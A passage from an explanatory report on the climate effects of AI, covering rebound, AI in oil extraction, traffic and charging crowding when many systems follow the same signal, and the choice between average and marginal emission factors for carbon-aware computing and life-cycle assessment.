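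For services that let people order a delivery on impulse, the ride-hailing figures are a better warning than any study of long-distance haulage. A restaurant meal brought by courier may replace a walk to the restaurant or dinner cooked at home.

### Cheaper oil and gas

Growth may be the intended effect in energy extraction, because an oil company that uses AI to choose drilling sites or run its wells wants more oil for less money.

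The fossil fuel industry's use of AI is well documented. Luccioni and colleagues cite technical reviews in which AI improves the efficiency and yield of exploration and drilling. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also reports that companies use AI extensively to find and produce hydrocarbons more cheaply, and that this slows the move to a low-carbon economy. Evidence for the size of the effect is much weaker, largely because the companies disclose so little.

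The best-known figure concerns a deal between Microsoft and ExxonMobil to expand oil and gas production in Texas and New Mexico by 50,000 barrels a day. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate by a coalition of Microsoft employees that the resulting emissions could exceed the company's carbon-removal target for that year by up to 640%. Microsoft left these emissions out of its carbon accounts.

The 50,000 barrels were the deal's goal, and the employees' figure is based on that number, so neither measures how much oil AI added.

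Even a reliable count of extra barrels wouldn't give the net effect on emissions. More oil from Texas pushes the world price down a little. Consumers respond by burning more, and some other producers respond by pumping less. In a simple competitive market, the share of the new oil that adds to world consumption is

$$\frac{d}{d+g}$$

where *d* is the size of the price elasticity of demand for oil, and *g* is the price elasticity of supply from other producers. If both are 0.3, half of the new oil adds to consumption and half displaces oil from elsewhere. If *g* is 0.6, only a third is additional, and if it is 0.1, three-quarters is.

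For example, 50,000 barrels a day is about 18 million barrels a year, which would emit about 7.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned, at roughly 0.4 tonnes per barrel. With the invented elasticities above, the additional emissions from burning oil would fall to between 2.4 and 5.5 million tonnes. Counting the emissions from every barrel therefore overstates the effect, while assuming that someone else would have pumped the same oil anyway sets it to zero without evidence.

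The net effect on emissions also depends on which supply is displaced. A barrel from an efficient well may replace one that took more energy to extract. Cheap gas may replace coal, which would reduce emissions from burning fuel, or it may delay a wind farm, which would increase them. If large producers cut output to defend the price, displacement will be larger than the simple formula predicts. The new wells and pipelines may also keep running after a cleaner alternative becomes affordable.

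Other uses of AI in the same industry can lower emissions. Luccioni and colleagues list detecting methane leaks with satellite images among AI's useful applications. But an oil company could use one system to find leaks and another to open new wells, and a report that covered only the leak detector would omit the larger question of how the new wells affect emissions.

### The dispute over net savings

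Whether AI will reduce emissions overall is still disputed. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, argued that existing AI applications could cut emissions by far more than data centres produce. Stern and colleagues, at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, reached a similar conclusion in June. e-mc2.gr's *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’* describes their scenarios, in which AI helps to integrate wind and solar power, find alternatives to meat, improve car batteries and nudge people towards greener choices. One of the researchers, Roberta Pierfederici, said that AI can speed up the development and adoption of clean technologies.

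The best argument for optimism is that AI can speed up the replacement of a polluting technology, which differs from making the old activity cheaper. A better battery that moves drivers from petrol to electricity can cut emissions even if people drive somewhat more, whereas a route planner for diesel lorries makes haulage cheaper without replacing the diesel.

Luccioni and colleagues consider claims of net benefit largely hypothetical and supported by little quantitative analysis. In their view, technical efficiency can't guarantee lower emissions, because emissions also depend on business incentives, policy and social habits. They reject the question of whether AI is "net positive or net negative" as too crude for such a complex system.

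Forecasts of runaway energy use by computers in the early 2000s didn't come true, partly because data centres became much more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues accept this but see no guarantee that AI's electricity use will follow the same pattern. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a simulation in which even a fourfold fall in AI's energy intensity makes a negligible difference to warming without new climate policy, partly because cheaper AI attracts more use.

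The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. The IEA compares potential savings from applications with emissions from data centres. Neither figure includes rebound, which the IEA separately warns may undercut the gains. Luccioni and colleagues centre their argument on rebound, but a plausible mechanism doesn't establish that rebound will be large enough to cancel the savings.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* is an attempt to model all of these effects together. In its modest scenario, AI affects economic growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and climate policy stays weak. Annual emissions in 2100 reach 76.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 61.8 billion without AI. Extra economic activity adds 12.8 billion tonnes and computing adds 9.9 billion, while AI's direct applications offset part of the increase.

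To cancel the rest, those applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy, its emissions per unit of output, by about 28%. The paper compares this with moving from Cambodia's present level to Greece's. If AI instead sets off growth on the scale of an industrial revolution, the required cut is about 90%, roughly the difference between Pakistan's level and Sweden's.

These results depend on assumptions about growth over 75 years, so they can't provide a rebound figure for the haulier. The extra activity is not all waste, because people in the model consume more. In the modest scenario, the climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains, and stronger climate policy, such as a carbon price, preserves most of those gains. The largest single addition in that scenario comes from economic growth, which comparisons that stop at data centres and applications leave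 out.

Direct evidence on rebound from AI is still missing. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, the 2026 review of 523 environmental studies, lists quantifying rebound among the main research gaps. Only 31% of the studies of systemic effects, or about 18 of the 523, address rebound, and research on systemic effects is mostly conceptual. The review treats rebound within computing as already happening, because AI's total electricity use keeps growing even as AI becomes more efficient. It describes rebound in industries that use AI, such as transport and manufacturing, only as a possibility.

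Computing's electricity use could have grown because people found new uses for AI that they would have paid for at the old price. To attribute the growth to efficiency, a researcher would have to estimate how much AI people would have used if it had stayed expensive. The haulier has the same problem when its orders rise by 9% in the year after it buys the planner, because a new shopping centre may have opened that year.

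## Checking what happens when many systems respond to the same signal

The haulier's planner forecasts how busy the motorway will be, but it leaves out the effect of the haulier's own lorries. That does little harm while only one firm uses it. But if every haulier buys the same planner, thousands of lorries may turn off onto the same quiet road at ten o'clock and congest it. This can happen even if cheaper haulage doesn't increase the number of deliveries.

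The traffic forecast here is a shared signal, meaning a price, forecast or recommendation that many optimisers act on at once. Checking that one user would gain by following such a signal isn't enough, because the gain may disappear when nearly everyone does.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Even if every traffic report is accurate, advice that is right for each driver can make the trip slower for everyone when they all follow it. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed how in 1968. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

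The drivers split evenly, because if one route were quicker, some would switch to it. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 cars use both narrow roads and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, which would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

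An app that recommends the quickest route in current traffic would be correct for each driver, but every trip would still take 80 minutes because the app ignores the delay each driver causes to others. If one driver went back to the old route through A, she would lose 5 minutes but take a car off a narrow road that 3,999 other people use. Each of them would save a hundredth of a minute, which adds up to about 40 minutes.

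This result occurs only when roads slow down as they fill, drivers each choose their own quickest route, and a link draws cars onto the roads most sensitive to traffic. It also depends on the number of drivers. In this example, the link shortens trips when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers. With 2,000, the trip falls from 55 minutes to 40. Between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, the link makes trips longer, and above 9,000 the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the link.

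A navigation app can create such a link without any construction, by showing drivers a back street that they didn't know about.

### What navigation apps do to traffic

*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulates how apps redistribute traffic around Interstate 210, a freeway near Los Angeles. Without apps, most drivers stay on the freeway even when it is slow and the surrounding roads are clear. As more drivers use an app, more of them take shortcuts on those roads, until the shortcuts take as long as the freeway. The freeway may become less congested, but the other roads have traffic lights and stop signs and weren't designed for that much traffic.

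Drivers can have equal travel times and still get a poor result, as Braess's drivers did when none of them could gain by switching. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) uses a mathematical model of two routes to show that apps can raise the average travel time, depending mainly on what share of drivers use them. A detailed traffic simulation supports the model. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) describes another way apps can cause delays, in which users and non-users end up on different streets and the city uses its road space less efficiently.

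In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google's own researchers Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City and estimated that the app saves its users 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. For users whom the app sent on a different route from their original one, the estimated savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. These averages cover only the app's users, so they don't show how it affected everyone else. They also reflect traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Arora and colleagues expected larger savings as congestion returned.

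A simulation of Florence, Milan and Rome suggests that the savings may not keep growing. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) tested six routing options from Bing, Google, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following the recommendations from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, while the rest took a slightly imperfect version of the fastest route. The companies don't disclose their algorithms, so it isn't clear how much of each recommendation comes from machine learning.

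In light traffic, emissions mostly fell steadily as more drivers followed the recommendations. In heavy traffic, the outcome depended on the city and the service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom options cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. In Rome, emissions were lowest at 20% adoption for Bing Maps and 40% for Google Maps. At higher adoption, both services eventually raised emissions above the level with no users, by 9.1% for Bing and 2.2% for Google.

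Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that Rome did worse because the services sent cars onto major roads that were already busy. In Milan, the major roads that received the extra traffic had been fairly empty. A saving in one city is therefore weak evidence that the same app would produce a saving in another.

Traffic in all three Italian cities moved towards main roads, the opposite of what happened around Interstate 210. In Milan, the share of emissions on motorways and other high-capacity roads rose from 10% to 26%. The results differ because drivers without an app stay on the freeway in the American simulation, whereas the Italian drivers already used many smaller roads. To predict whether an app will fill residential streets, an analyst needs to know which routes people take now.

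The Italian simulation may exaggerate the crowding. Its recommendations were based on typical traffic, so the services couldn't steer drivers away from jams the services had just helped to cause, as an app with live data can. But live data may not be enough, because the drivers in Braess's example still take 80 minutes with perfect information.

Choosing routes to save fuel doesn't avoid the problem either. TomTom's eco-routing, which balances travel time against fuel, followed much the same pattern as the other options in the three cities. It did better than most in Rome, where emissions were lowest at 70% adoption. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* warns that giving each driver the route with the lowest emissions for their own car could produce more total emissions than giving each the fastest route. Cars that crowd onto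 one economical road slow each other down and burn more fuel per mile. This work is preliminary, but the reasoning is the same as in Braess's network. To reduce total emissions, the app would have to count the extra fuel each car causes others to burn.

### When the price reacts a day late

Electricity prices add a delay. Suppose a supplier sets today's midnight price from yesterday's midnight load, and customers' devices then adjust today's load to today's price:

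$$p_t = a + bL_{t-1}, \qquad L_t = c - dp_t$$

Here *L* is the load in megawatts (MW) and *p* is the price in euros per megawatt-hour (€/MWh). The price rises by *b* €/MWh for each extra megawatt, and customers cut their load by *d* megawatts for each extra €/MWh. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$L_t = c - ad - bd\,L_{t-1}$$

At one load, nothing changes from day to day. If something pushes the load away from that balance, the gap changes sign every day and its size is multiplied by *bd*. The swings die out if *bd* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The units of *b* and *d* cancel, so *bd* is a plain number.

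In this example, *a* is 20, *b* is 0.02, and the load and price balance at 2,000 MW and €60. If *d* is 40 (and *c* is 4,400), then *bd* is 0.8. One cold night raises the load to 2,100 MW, which raises the next day's price to €62. The devices then cut the load to 1,920 MW, and the price drops to €58.40 the day after. If *d* is 80 (and *c* is 6,800), then *bd* is 1.6, and the same cold night has a very different result.

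| Day | Load with *d* = 40 (MW) | Load with *d* = 80 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the cold night | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 1,920 | 1,840 |
| 2 | 2,064 | 2,256 |
| 3 | 1,949 | 1,590 |
| 4 | 2,041 | 2,655 |

The swings in the last column can't grow forever, because batteries fill up and chargers have a maximum power. The swings could still overload equipment before reaching those limits.

The value of *d* grows with the number of customers who respond. If 100,000 homes with smart chargers produce a *d* of 40, then 200,000 homes produce a *d* of 80. The loop stops settling at 125,000 homes, where *bd* reaches 1, even with the same software. A successful pilot with 10,000 homes would not reveal this problem.

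Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, prove a more general condition, which is that the market settles if consumers' responsiveness to price divided by producers' responsiveness stays below one at every price. When supply and demand are straight lines and responsiveness is measured as a slope, this ratio is *bd*. In their basic case, the grid operator predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. They say that some forecasting methods popular among operators are variations on this.

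The proof is theoretical and leaves out congested power lines and limits on generating capacity. It still complicates energy policy, because batteries and flexible demand can help a grid absorb wind and solar power but also make consumers more responsive to price, which raises the ratio. Delayed reactions can similarly amplify changes in orders along a supply chain.

### Charging at the same cheap hour

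Many devices can also start drawing power at the same time on a single night. Suppose ten neighbours have electric cars with 7-kilowatt chargers. Each car needs two hours of charging, and the cheap tariff runs from ten at night until six in the morning. If the neighbours spread the charging evenly, they draw 17.5 kilowatts all night. But even ordinary timers could start all ten cars at ten o'clock, and the cars would then draw 70 kilowatts until midnight and nothing afterwards.

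*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. The researchers randomly chose some owners to receive 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home during off-peak hours. They then calculated the load as if each group of ten cars shared one local transformer. The reward moved charging out of the evening as intended, but the cars then charged at the same time. As a result, the calculated load exceeded the transformers' limits more than twice as often as it had during peak hours before the trial.

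The trial recorded how real owners behaved, but it used hypothetical transformers on which every home had an electric car. The researchers also gave more weight to transformers with tight limits. The trial is good evidence that a period of cheap electricity can lead owners to charge at the same time, but it doesn't show how often transformers in Alberta would overload today.

Home batteries can also create a new peak in demand. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, cites a randomised British trial of batteries in 708 low-income homes, whose tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 am. The homes' average demand on the grid peaked at 2 am, about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

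Simulations often predict much larger peaks, but there is good reason to doubt them. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 38 simulations of electric cars that respond to prices and finds that 34 fix the prices in advance. In a real market, millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would raise its price, and some cars would then charge at another time.

Hirth simulated this for 100 German households, using conventional optimisation to choose the cheapest charging plan. In the versions below, half the households have a car or a battery that responds to prices and can send power back to the grid. The percentages show how the neighbourhood's peak changes compared with having no such cars or batteries.

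| Type of peak | Prices fixed in advance | Prices that respond to charging |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, power drawn from the grid | +260% | +5% |
| Cars, power sent back to the grid | +115% | −6% |
| Home batteries, power drawn from the grid | +83% | −6% |

The figures for cars adjust for the extra electricity the cars use. Without this adjustment, the 5% increase becomes roughly 25%, and the transformer has to carry the unadjusted load. That increase is still far smaller than the simulations with fixed prices suggest.

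The result also depends on electric cars being spread evenly across the country. If only a quarter of neighbourhoods have this many, the peak in those neighbourhoods rises by about three-quarters, because the national price responds too weakly to prevent this. Another German simulation in Hirth's review, covering over 16,000 local grids, found that responsive prices reduced the crowding, but cars still added up to 40 gigawatts in single hours.

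Hirth assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers will respond, although he notes anecdotal evidence that they currently don't. His model also calculates the balance between price and charging directly. The same kind of calculation would miss the growing swings in the day-late example, because the balance is 2,000 MW whether *d* is 40 or 80. In the battery paper, Hirth discusses a related problem that can arise when many identical batteries face prices announced in advance. A slightly cheaper hour can attract all of them. Once retailers expect them to charge in that hour, it becomes the most expensive, and charging can flip back and forth between hours.

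The simulations with fixed prices are the better guide for the parcel carrier. Its forty vans have a large effect on one substation but hardly affect the national price, and a cheap tariff that always starts at midnight doesn't become more expensive on a busy night. A government planning for millions of cars on hourly prices should give more weight to Hirth's lower figures.

### Testing for crowding

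Before deployment, an analyst can model adoption rising from 0% to 100% and plot the total outcome at each step. The analyst should show results for users and non-users separately, because an app can help one group at the other's expense. The test should cover both busy and quiet conditions. If the total outcome improves up to 40% adoption and then gets worse, a trial at 5% can't show that a national launch is safe.

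For electricity, it helps to run the model once with fixed prices and once with prices that respond to demand. If the new demand peak appears only with fixed prices, the outcome depends on how well retailers anticipate their customers' behaviour. The analyst should then repeat the test for a single street with many electric cars.

After deployment, the simplest sign of crowding is a cluster of start times just after a price changes. Detecting it requires data recorded more often than once an hour. If the carrier's forty vans all charge only from midnight to 12:15, the hourly average is 110 kilowatts, but the peak is 440. Software that moves computing jobs to hours with low forecast carbon emissions needs the same check.

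A second measure is the coincidence factor, which is the group's peak load divided by the sum of its members' separate peaks. A value of 1 means all members peak at the same time. In Hirth's simulation of cars with fixed prices, the factor rose from 0.30 to 0.66. A load that alternates between high and low from day to day suggests a delayed price loop, which the analyst can check for by estimating *b* and *d*. Weather can produce similar patterns, so the analyst should also compare the load with that of customers on a flat tariff, although those who share a cable with the group may also be affected.

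### Remedies and their costs

Random delays are the cheapest remedy. If the ten neighbours' chargers each start at a random time in the first six hours of the cheap period, about three run at once in the middle of the night, and the average load then is 23 kilowatts instead of 70. Every car is still ready by six. But at any given moment in those middle hours, there is about a one-in-five chance that five or more cars are charging. Random delays work better for a city than for a small transformer, because chance spreads the load more evenly across many cars than across ten. They also leave less time to fix a charger that was due to start late and fails.

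Devices can also respond more gradually. In the example where *bd* is 1.6, suppose they move only halfway towards their preferred load each day. After the cold night, the load goes from 2,100 MW to 1,970 and then 2,009, so the swings shrink quickly. The drawback is that devices also respond more slowly when electricity really is scarce.

Staggered prices give different groups of customers different cheap hours, which splits one large peak into several smaller ones. But neighbours then pay different prices at the same moment, which may seem unfair, and some customers will draw power when it costs more to produce. Another option is to change what customers pay to use the network. One German simulation in Hirth's review found that full adoption of hourly pricing raised grid reinforcement costs from €22 million to €55 million under ordinary network charges, while a different charge structure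 kept the increase below €1 million. The simulation used fixed prices, so it may overstate the benefit.

*A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) suggests adjusting speed limits on roads that attract a lot of traffic. In its simulations, this spreads drivers over more routes without making travel less efficient overall. The approach doesn't require the app companies' cooperation, but a lower limit also applies at night, when there is no heavy traffic to spread out.

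An electricity supplier could send a better signal by anticipating how its customers will react. It could then solve the two equations together and announce the balancing price of €60 at once. It would need a good estimate of *d*, which changes whenever people buy more cars or batteries.

Google tried something similar on real roads in a six-month experiment in ten US cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 busy road segments per city, towards alternatives with similar travel times. The change affected under 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%, and estimated fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5–1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

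This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although it comes from the company that runs the app. The gains are small, but so was the intervention, and drivers without the app benefited too. People who live beside the alternative roads bear some of the burden. In Atlanta, for example, traffic moved from a central highway to roads around the edge of the area. Steering more trips might bring larger gains, but the app could run out of alternatives that take about the same time.

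Central control can prevent crowding most directly because it decides when each car charges. In the Alberta experiment, a third group of owners let an app schedule their charging around the transformer's limit. This reduced overloads in peak hours without creating new ones at night. Owners who stayed active overrode the schedule less than 1% of the time. However, 20 of the 70 cars in this group left the experiment, compared with 9 of the 70 in the off-peak reward group. Software problems explain some of the departures, but Bailey and colleagues can't rule out dissatisfaction as another cause.

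Those owners had volunteered for an experiment, which most people don't do. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) describe a trial with 12,174 households that owned electric cars in San Mateo County, California. With no monthly payment, only 1.0% of households offered managed charging signed up. With a payment of $40 a month, about 15% of an average electricity bill, 4.6% signed up. Even the households that joined rarely switched the feature on. They conclude that the social benefits in this setting were probably smaller than the payments needed to enrol people.

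The carrier has an easier task because it owns all forty vans. If each van needs two hours, the carrier can charge ten at a time from midnight, which cuts the substation's midnight load from 1,060 kilowatts to 730, well below its limit. But the last ten vans finish at eight in the morning, so if a charger fails at seven, its van leaves half-charged or late.

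## Choosing how to measure the environmental effect

Charging ten vans at a time protects the carrier's substation. Whether this also reduces emissions depends partly on how the carrier counts them, because two respectable methods can give opposite answers.

Both methods multiply the electricity used by an emission factor, in kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (kg/MWh). They differ in which factor they use. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, compare three. The average rate is a grid's total emissions *E* divided by its total consumption *D*. A marginal rate is the change in emissions divided by the change in consumption that caused it:

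$$\text{average rate}=\frac{E}{D}\qquad\qquad \text{marginal rate}=\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta D}$$

The short-run marginal rate assumes that power stations and lines stay as they are, so it reflects whichever station raises its output when demand rises. The long-run marginal rate also accounts for power stations that open or close because demand has changed.

### One move, three answers

Suppose a cloud company's software moves 100 MWh of computing from region A to region B. Gas supplies all of region A's electricity at 400 kg/MWh, so A's average and short-run marginal rates are both 400. In region B, hydropower supplies three-quarters of the electricity and coal supplies the rest at 800 kg/MWh. If hydropower counts as zero, B's average is 200. But the dams are already producing all they can, so the coal plant meets any extra demand, and B's marginal rate is 800.

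The company's emissions fall from 40 tonnes to 20 when calculated with average emission rates. With short-run marginal rates, the gas plants in A emit 40 tonnes less and the coal plant in B emits 80 tonnes more, so the move adds a net 40 tonnes.

Using the average hides the increase by spreading it over everyone in region B. If B used 1,000 MWh before the move, its emissions rise from 200 tonnes to 280 and its average from 200 to about 255 kg/MWh. The company's 100 MWh then count as about 25 tonnes, and the other 55 or so are added to the accounts of the region's other customers, who have changed nothing.

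A third answer is possible if the computing stays in B for ten years and energy companies build wind farms partly to serve it.

| Emission rate | Region A (kg/MWh) | Region B (kg/MWh) | Effect of moving 100 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, before the move | 400 | 200 | 20 tonnes saved |
| Short-run marginal | 400 | 800 | 40 tonnes added |
| Long-run marginal (invented) | 300 | 150 | 15 tonnes saved |

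### What carbon-aware computing saves

Carbon-aware computing means running flexible jobs when or where electricity has the lowest emission factor. The schedulers in the studies below are conventional algorithms, although marginal emission factors often come from models trained on past grid data.

In *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024) simulated such schedulers with hourly data from 65 regions for 2022. In 36 of the regions, the average and marginal rates tended to move in opposite directions over the day. The scheduler could delay one-hour jobs by up to a day and had perfect forecasts of the rates. Following the average rate cut emissions by 18% as measured by that rate, but raised them as measured by the marginal rate. Following the marginal rate cut emissions by 11% as measured by the marginal rate,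 but raised them as measured by the average.

Moving jobs between regions appeared to save about 87% when measured by the rate the scheduler followed, whichever rate that was, and a smaller amount when measured by the other. But the scheduler could send any job to the cleanest of the 65 regions. If everyone did that, a real region would run out of spare clean power, which is the crowding problem again.

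Ontario resembles region B. Most of its electricity comes from nuclear and hydropower, so its average rate is almost always lower than California's. Yet Sukprasert and colleagues warn that a large new load could cause Ontario's gas plants to start up, while California may have solar or wind power that would otherwise go to waste. In their example, computing would therefore go to Ontario under the average rate but to California under the marginal rate.

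Those percentages depend on estimated rates. Researchers can calculate the emissions directly by simulating a grid, as Lindberg, Abdennadher and colleagues (2021) did in *A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting*. They put four data centres of 250 megawatts each on a standard test grid, let each move up to a fifth of its load, and simulated a year of operation. They used four signals to guide the moves.

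| Signal that the data centres followed | Predicted change in the grid's emissions | Actual change in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal rate at each location | −2.45% | −1.44% |
| Average rate of each region | −1.42% | −0.68% |
| Electricity price | −1.12% | −0.68% |
| Unused low-carbon capacity in each region | −0.27% | +0.14% |

Following the average rate still reduced emissions here, but by less than half as much as following the marginal rate. All four predictions were too optimistic, mainly because moving the load changed which power lines and generators were at their limits. Unused clean capacity did worst because full power lines could keep it from reaching the data centre. Lindberg and colleagues calculated the marginal rate from complete information about the grid, which grid operators don't publish, so it had an advantage that it would lack in practice.

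A smaller model shows why the average emissions rate can mislead. Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, simulated three generators and consumers who use less electricity when that rate is high. When the cheapest generator was the dirtiest, the average was high and consumers cut demand by 33%, but emissions fell by only 21% because the cleaner, more expensive generators reduced their output. When the cheapest generator was also the cleanest, the average was low and consumers cut demand by less than 3%, but emissions fell by 6.5% because the dirtiest generator reduced its output. The average therefore prompted the larger cut in demand on the grid where each megawatt-hour saved reduced emissions less.

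None of these studies measured savings at a working data centre. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) notes that Google's load-shifting system followed the average rate, so the choice has mattered in practice too.

### Which factor suits which decision

The theoretical case for marginal rates is that moving electricity use changes the output of particular power stations, and only marginal rates are meant to identify them. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), a paper on choosing where to run language models, argues on this basis that average rates systematically misjudge such moves.

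The practical objection is that nobody can observe a marginal rate. An operator can measure what each power station produced, but has to estimate what it would have produced if demand had been slightly lower. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, point out that different models can give drastically different estimates, and no measurement can settle which is right. The rate can also be hard to predict. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days in January 2023, one week apart, and found that the average rate followed a similar pattern on both while the marginal rate varied significantly.

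Electricity Maps, a company that sells carbon data, stopped offering marginal emissions rates in 2025 because of doubts that anyone could verify them. Its page *About marginal emissions* quotes the German grid operator 50Hertz, which says it is "never possible to find out retrospectively whether the signal is correct". Both Electricity Maps and its competitor WattTime, which sells marginal estimates, have a commercial interest in the argument, but WattTime also acknowledges that marginal emissions can't be measured directly.

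Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators report excess power, meaning electricity that the grid could produce but can't currently use. A data centre would then know how much it could consume before another power station had to start up, which it can't learn from a marginal rate. In their invented example, an inflexible coal plant produces too much from three to eight in the morning. The marginal rate is high during those hours and discourages consumption, even though nobody would have to burn more coal to meet the extra demand. The proposal is attractive, but the poor result for unused capacity in the test grid is a reason for caution. That test counted idle hydropower, nuclear power and storage across a whole region, whereas a useful figure would have to cover only power that can reach the data centre.

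Much of the disagreement is resolved once the two sides state what they will use the number for. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions accounts, forbids marginal factors in a company's location-based "Scope 2" total, which covers purchased electricity. This total requires dividing a grid's emissions among its customers, and average factors ensure that the shares add up. According to *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, the same organisation recommends marginal rates for estimating the effect of an action that changes electricity use. A company may therefore need both numbers, and they may have opposite signs.

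The short-run marginal rate is also a poor guide for a change that lasts years. Gagnon and Cole tested the three rates on a model of the US grid by adding electricity demand in 31 daily patterns and following the results for 20 years. The typical error (root mean square) was 476 kg/MWh for the short-run marginal rate, 201 for the average and 131 for the long-run marginal rate. The short-run rate was too high for every pattern because it left out the wind and solar farms that companies built in response to the extra demand.

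The average rate was more accurate than the short-run rate only by luck. It overstated the contribution of nuclear and hydropower and understated that of wind and solar, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. The test favoured the long-run rate, because the same model produced both the rate and the outcome it was used to predict. A real grid might develop differently from the modelled one.

The difference is large enough to affect the carrier's plans. *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions* (Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues, 2022) compares estimates for a US government target for electric vehicles. The short-run rate is 591–631 kg/MWh, and the long-run rate is 286–336 kg/MWh. If 90% of the charging happens between 8 am and 4 pm, the long-run rate drops to 200–286 kg/MWh, because regular daytime demand encourages companies to build solar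 farms.

If the invented carrier were in the United States and its forty vans charged for two hours every night, they would use about 320 MWh a year. Generating that electricity would emit roughly 190–200 tonnes of carbon dioxide by the short-run estimate and 90–110 by the long-run one. Daytime charging might reduce emissions further, but the vans are out delivering during the day.

A reasonable choice of measure for common decisions would be:

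| Decision | Measure to start with | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting last year's emissions from electricity | Average | Whether the figure is being passed off as the effect of a decision |
| Moving a small computing job tonight | Short-run marginal | Whether a second provider's estimate has the same sign |
| Buying electric vans or choosing a data-centre site | Long-run marginal | Several forecasts of what companies will build |
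| Moving a large load that could fill a power line | Simulation of the grid with and without the move | Whether the lines can carry it |

Gagnon and Cole suggest that changes lasting five years or more usually justify a long-run rate in the United States, because of how far ahead grid planners work. The last row follows from the test grid, where the predictions failed as power lines filled up. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) also argues that multiplying a shifted load by a published carbon signal can't capture the shift's effect on the grid.

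*Corridor-Level Impacts of Battery-Electric Heavy-Duty Trucks and the Effects of Policy* uses marginal rates for electric lorries but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about this choice, and that some prefer average rates because the added demand is long-term. The carrier should calculate its result with more than one rate and say so if the sign changes.

### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment covers more than electricity, adding up environmental burdens from mining the materials to disposing of the product. Its two forms parallel the two sides of the dispute over rates. An attributional assessment estimates a product's share of existing emissions, while a consequential assessment estimates how a decision changes total emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions Driven by Vehicle Electrification* explains that the first typically uses average electricity factors and the second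 frequently uses marginal ones.

Attributional and consequential assessments can differ even when no electricity is involved. Suppose a diesel van emits 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a round with 100 parcels. An attributional assessment assigns 200 grams to each parcel. If the van has room for one more parcel to a house it already visits, the consequential figure for that parcel is close to zero. If the van is full and the parcel needs a second van, the figure could be several kilograms.

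The choice of method can determine whether a technology is judged worth having. Direct air capture machines, which remove carbon dioxide from the air, need a lot of energy. *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods Can Determine Whether Direct Air Capture with Storage Achieves Net Removal* states its conclusion in its title. This assessment uses both short-run and long-run marginal factors, because a plant's demand can vary by the hour and also last for years.

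### Using L.1480 on the route planner

L.1480, the ITU method introduced earlier, applies life-cycle thinking to digital technology. It compares emissions with the technology to emissions in a reference scenario without it. Someone assessing the carrier's planner this way would first state the assessment's purpose and what it covers, such as delivering one city's parcels for a year. They would then describe the reference scenario, trace the planner's effects, collect data, calculate the result and report the uncertainties.

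The choice of reference scenario, or baseline, can matter more than any later step. Suppose the carrier emitted 1,000 tonnes last year and 900 this year, after buying the planner. It had already ordered some electric vans, which would have cut emissions to 940 tonnes without the planner. The planner therefore saved 40 tonnes, whereas a comparison with last year would credit it with 100.

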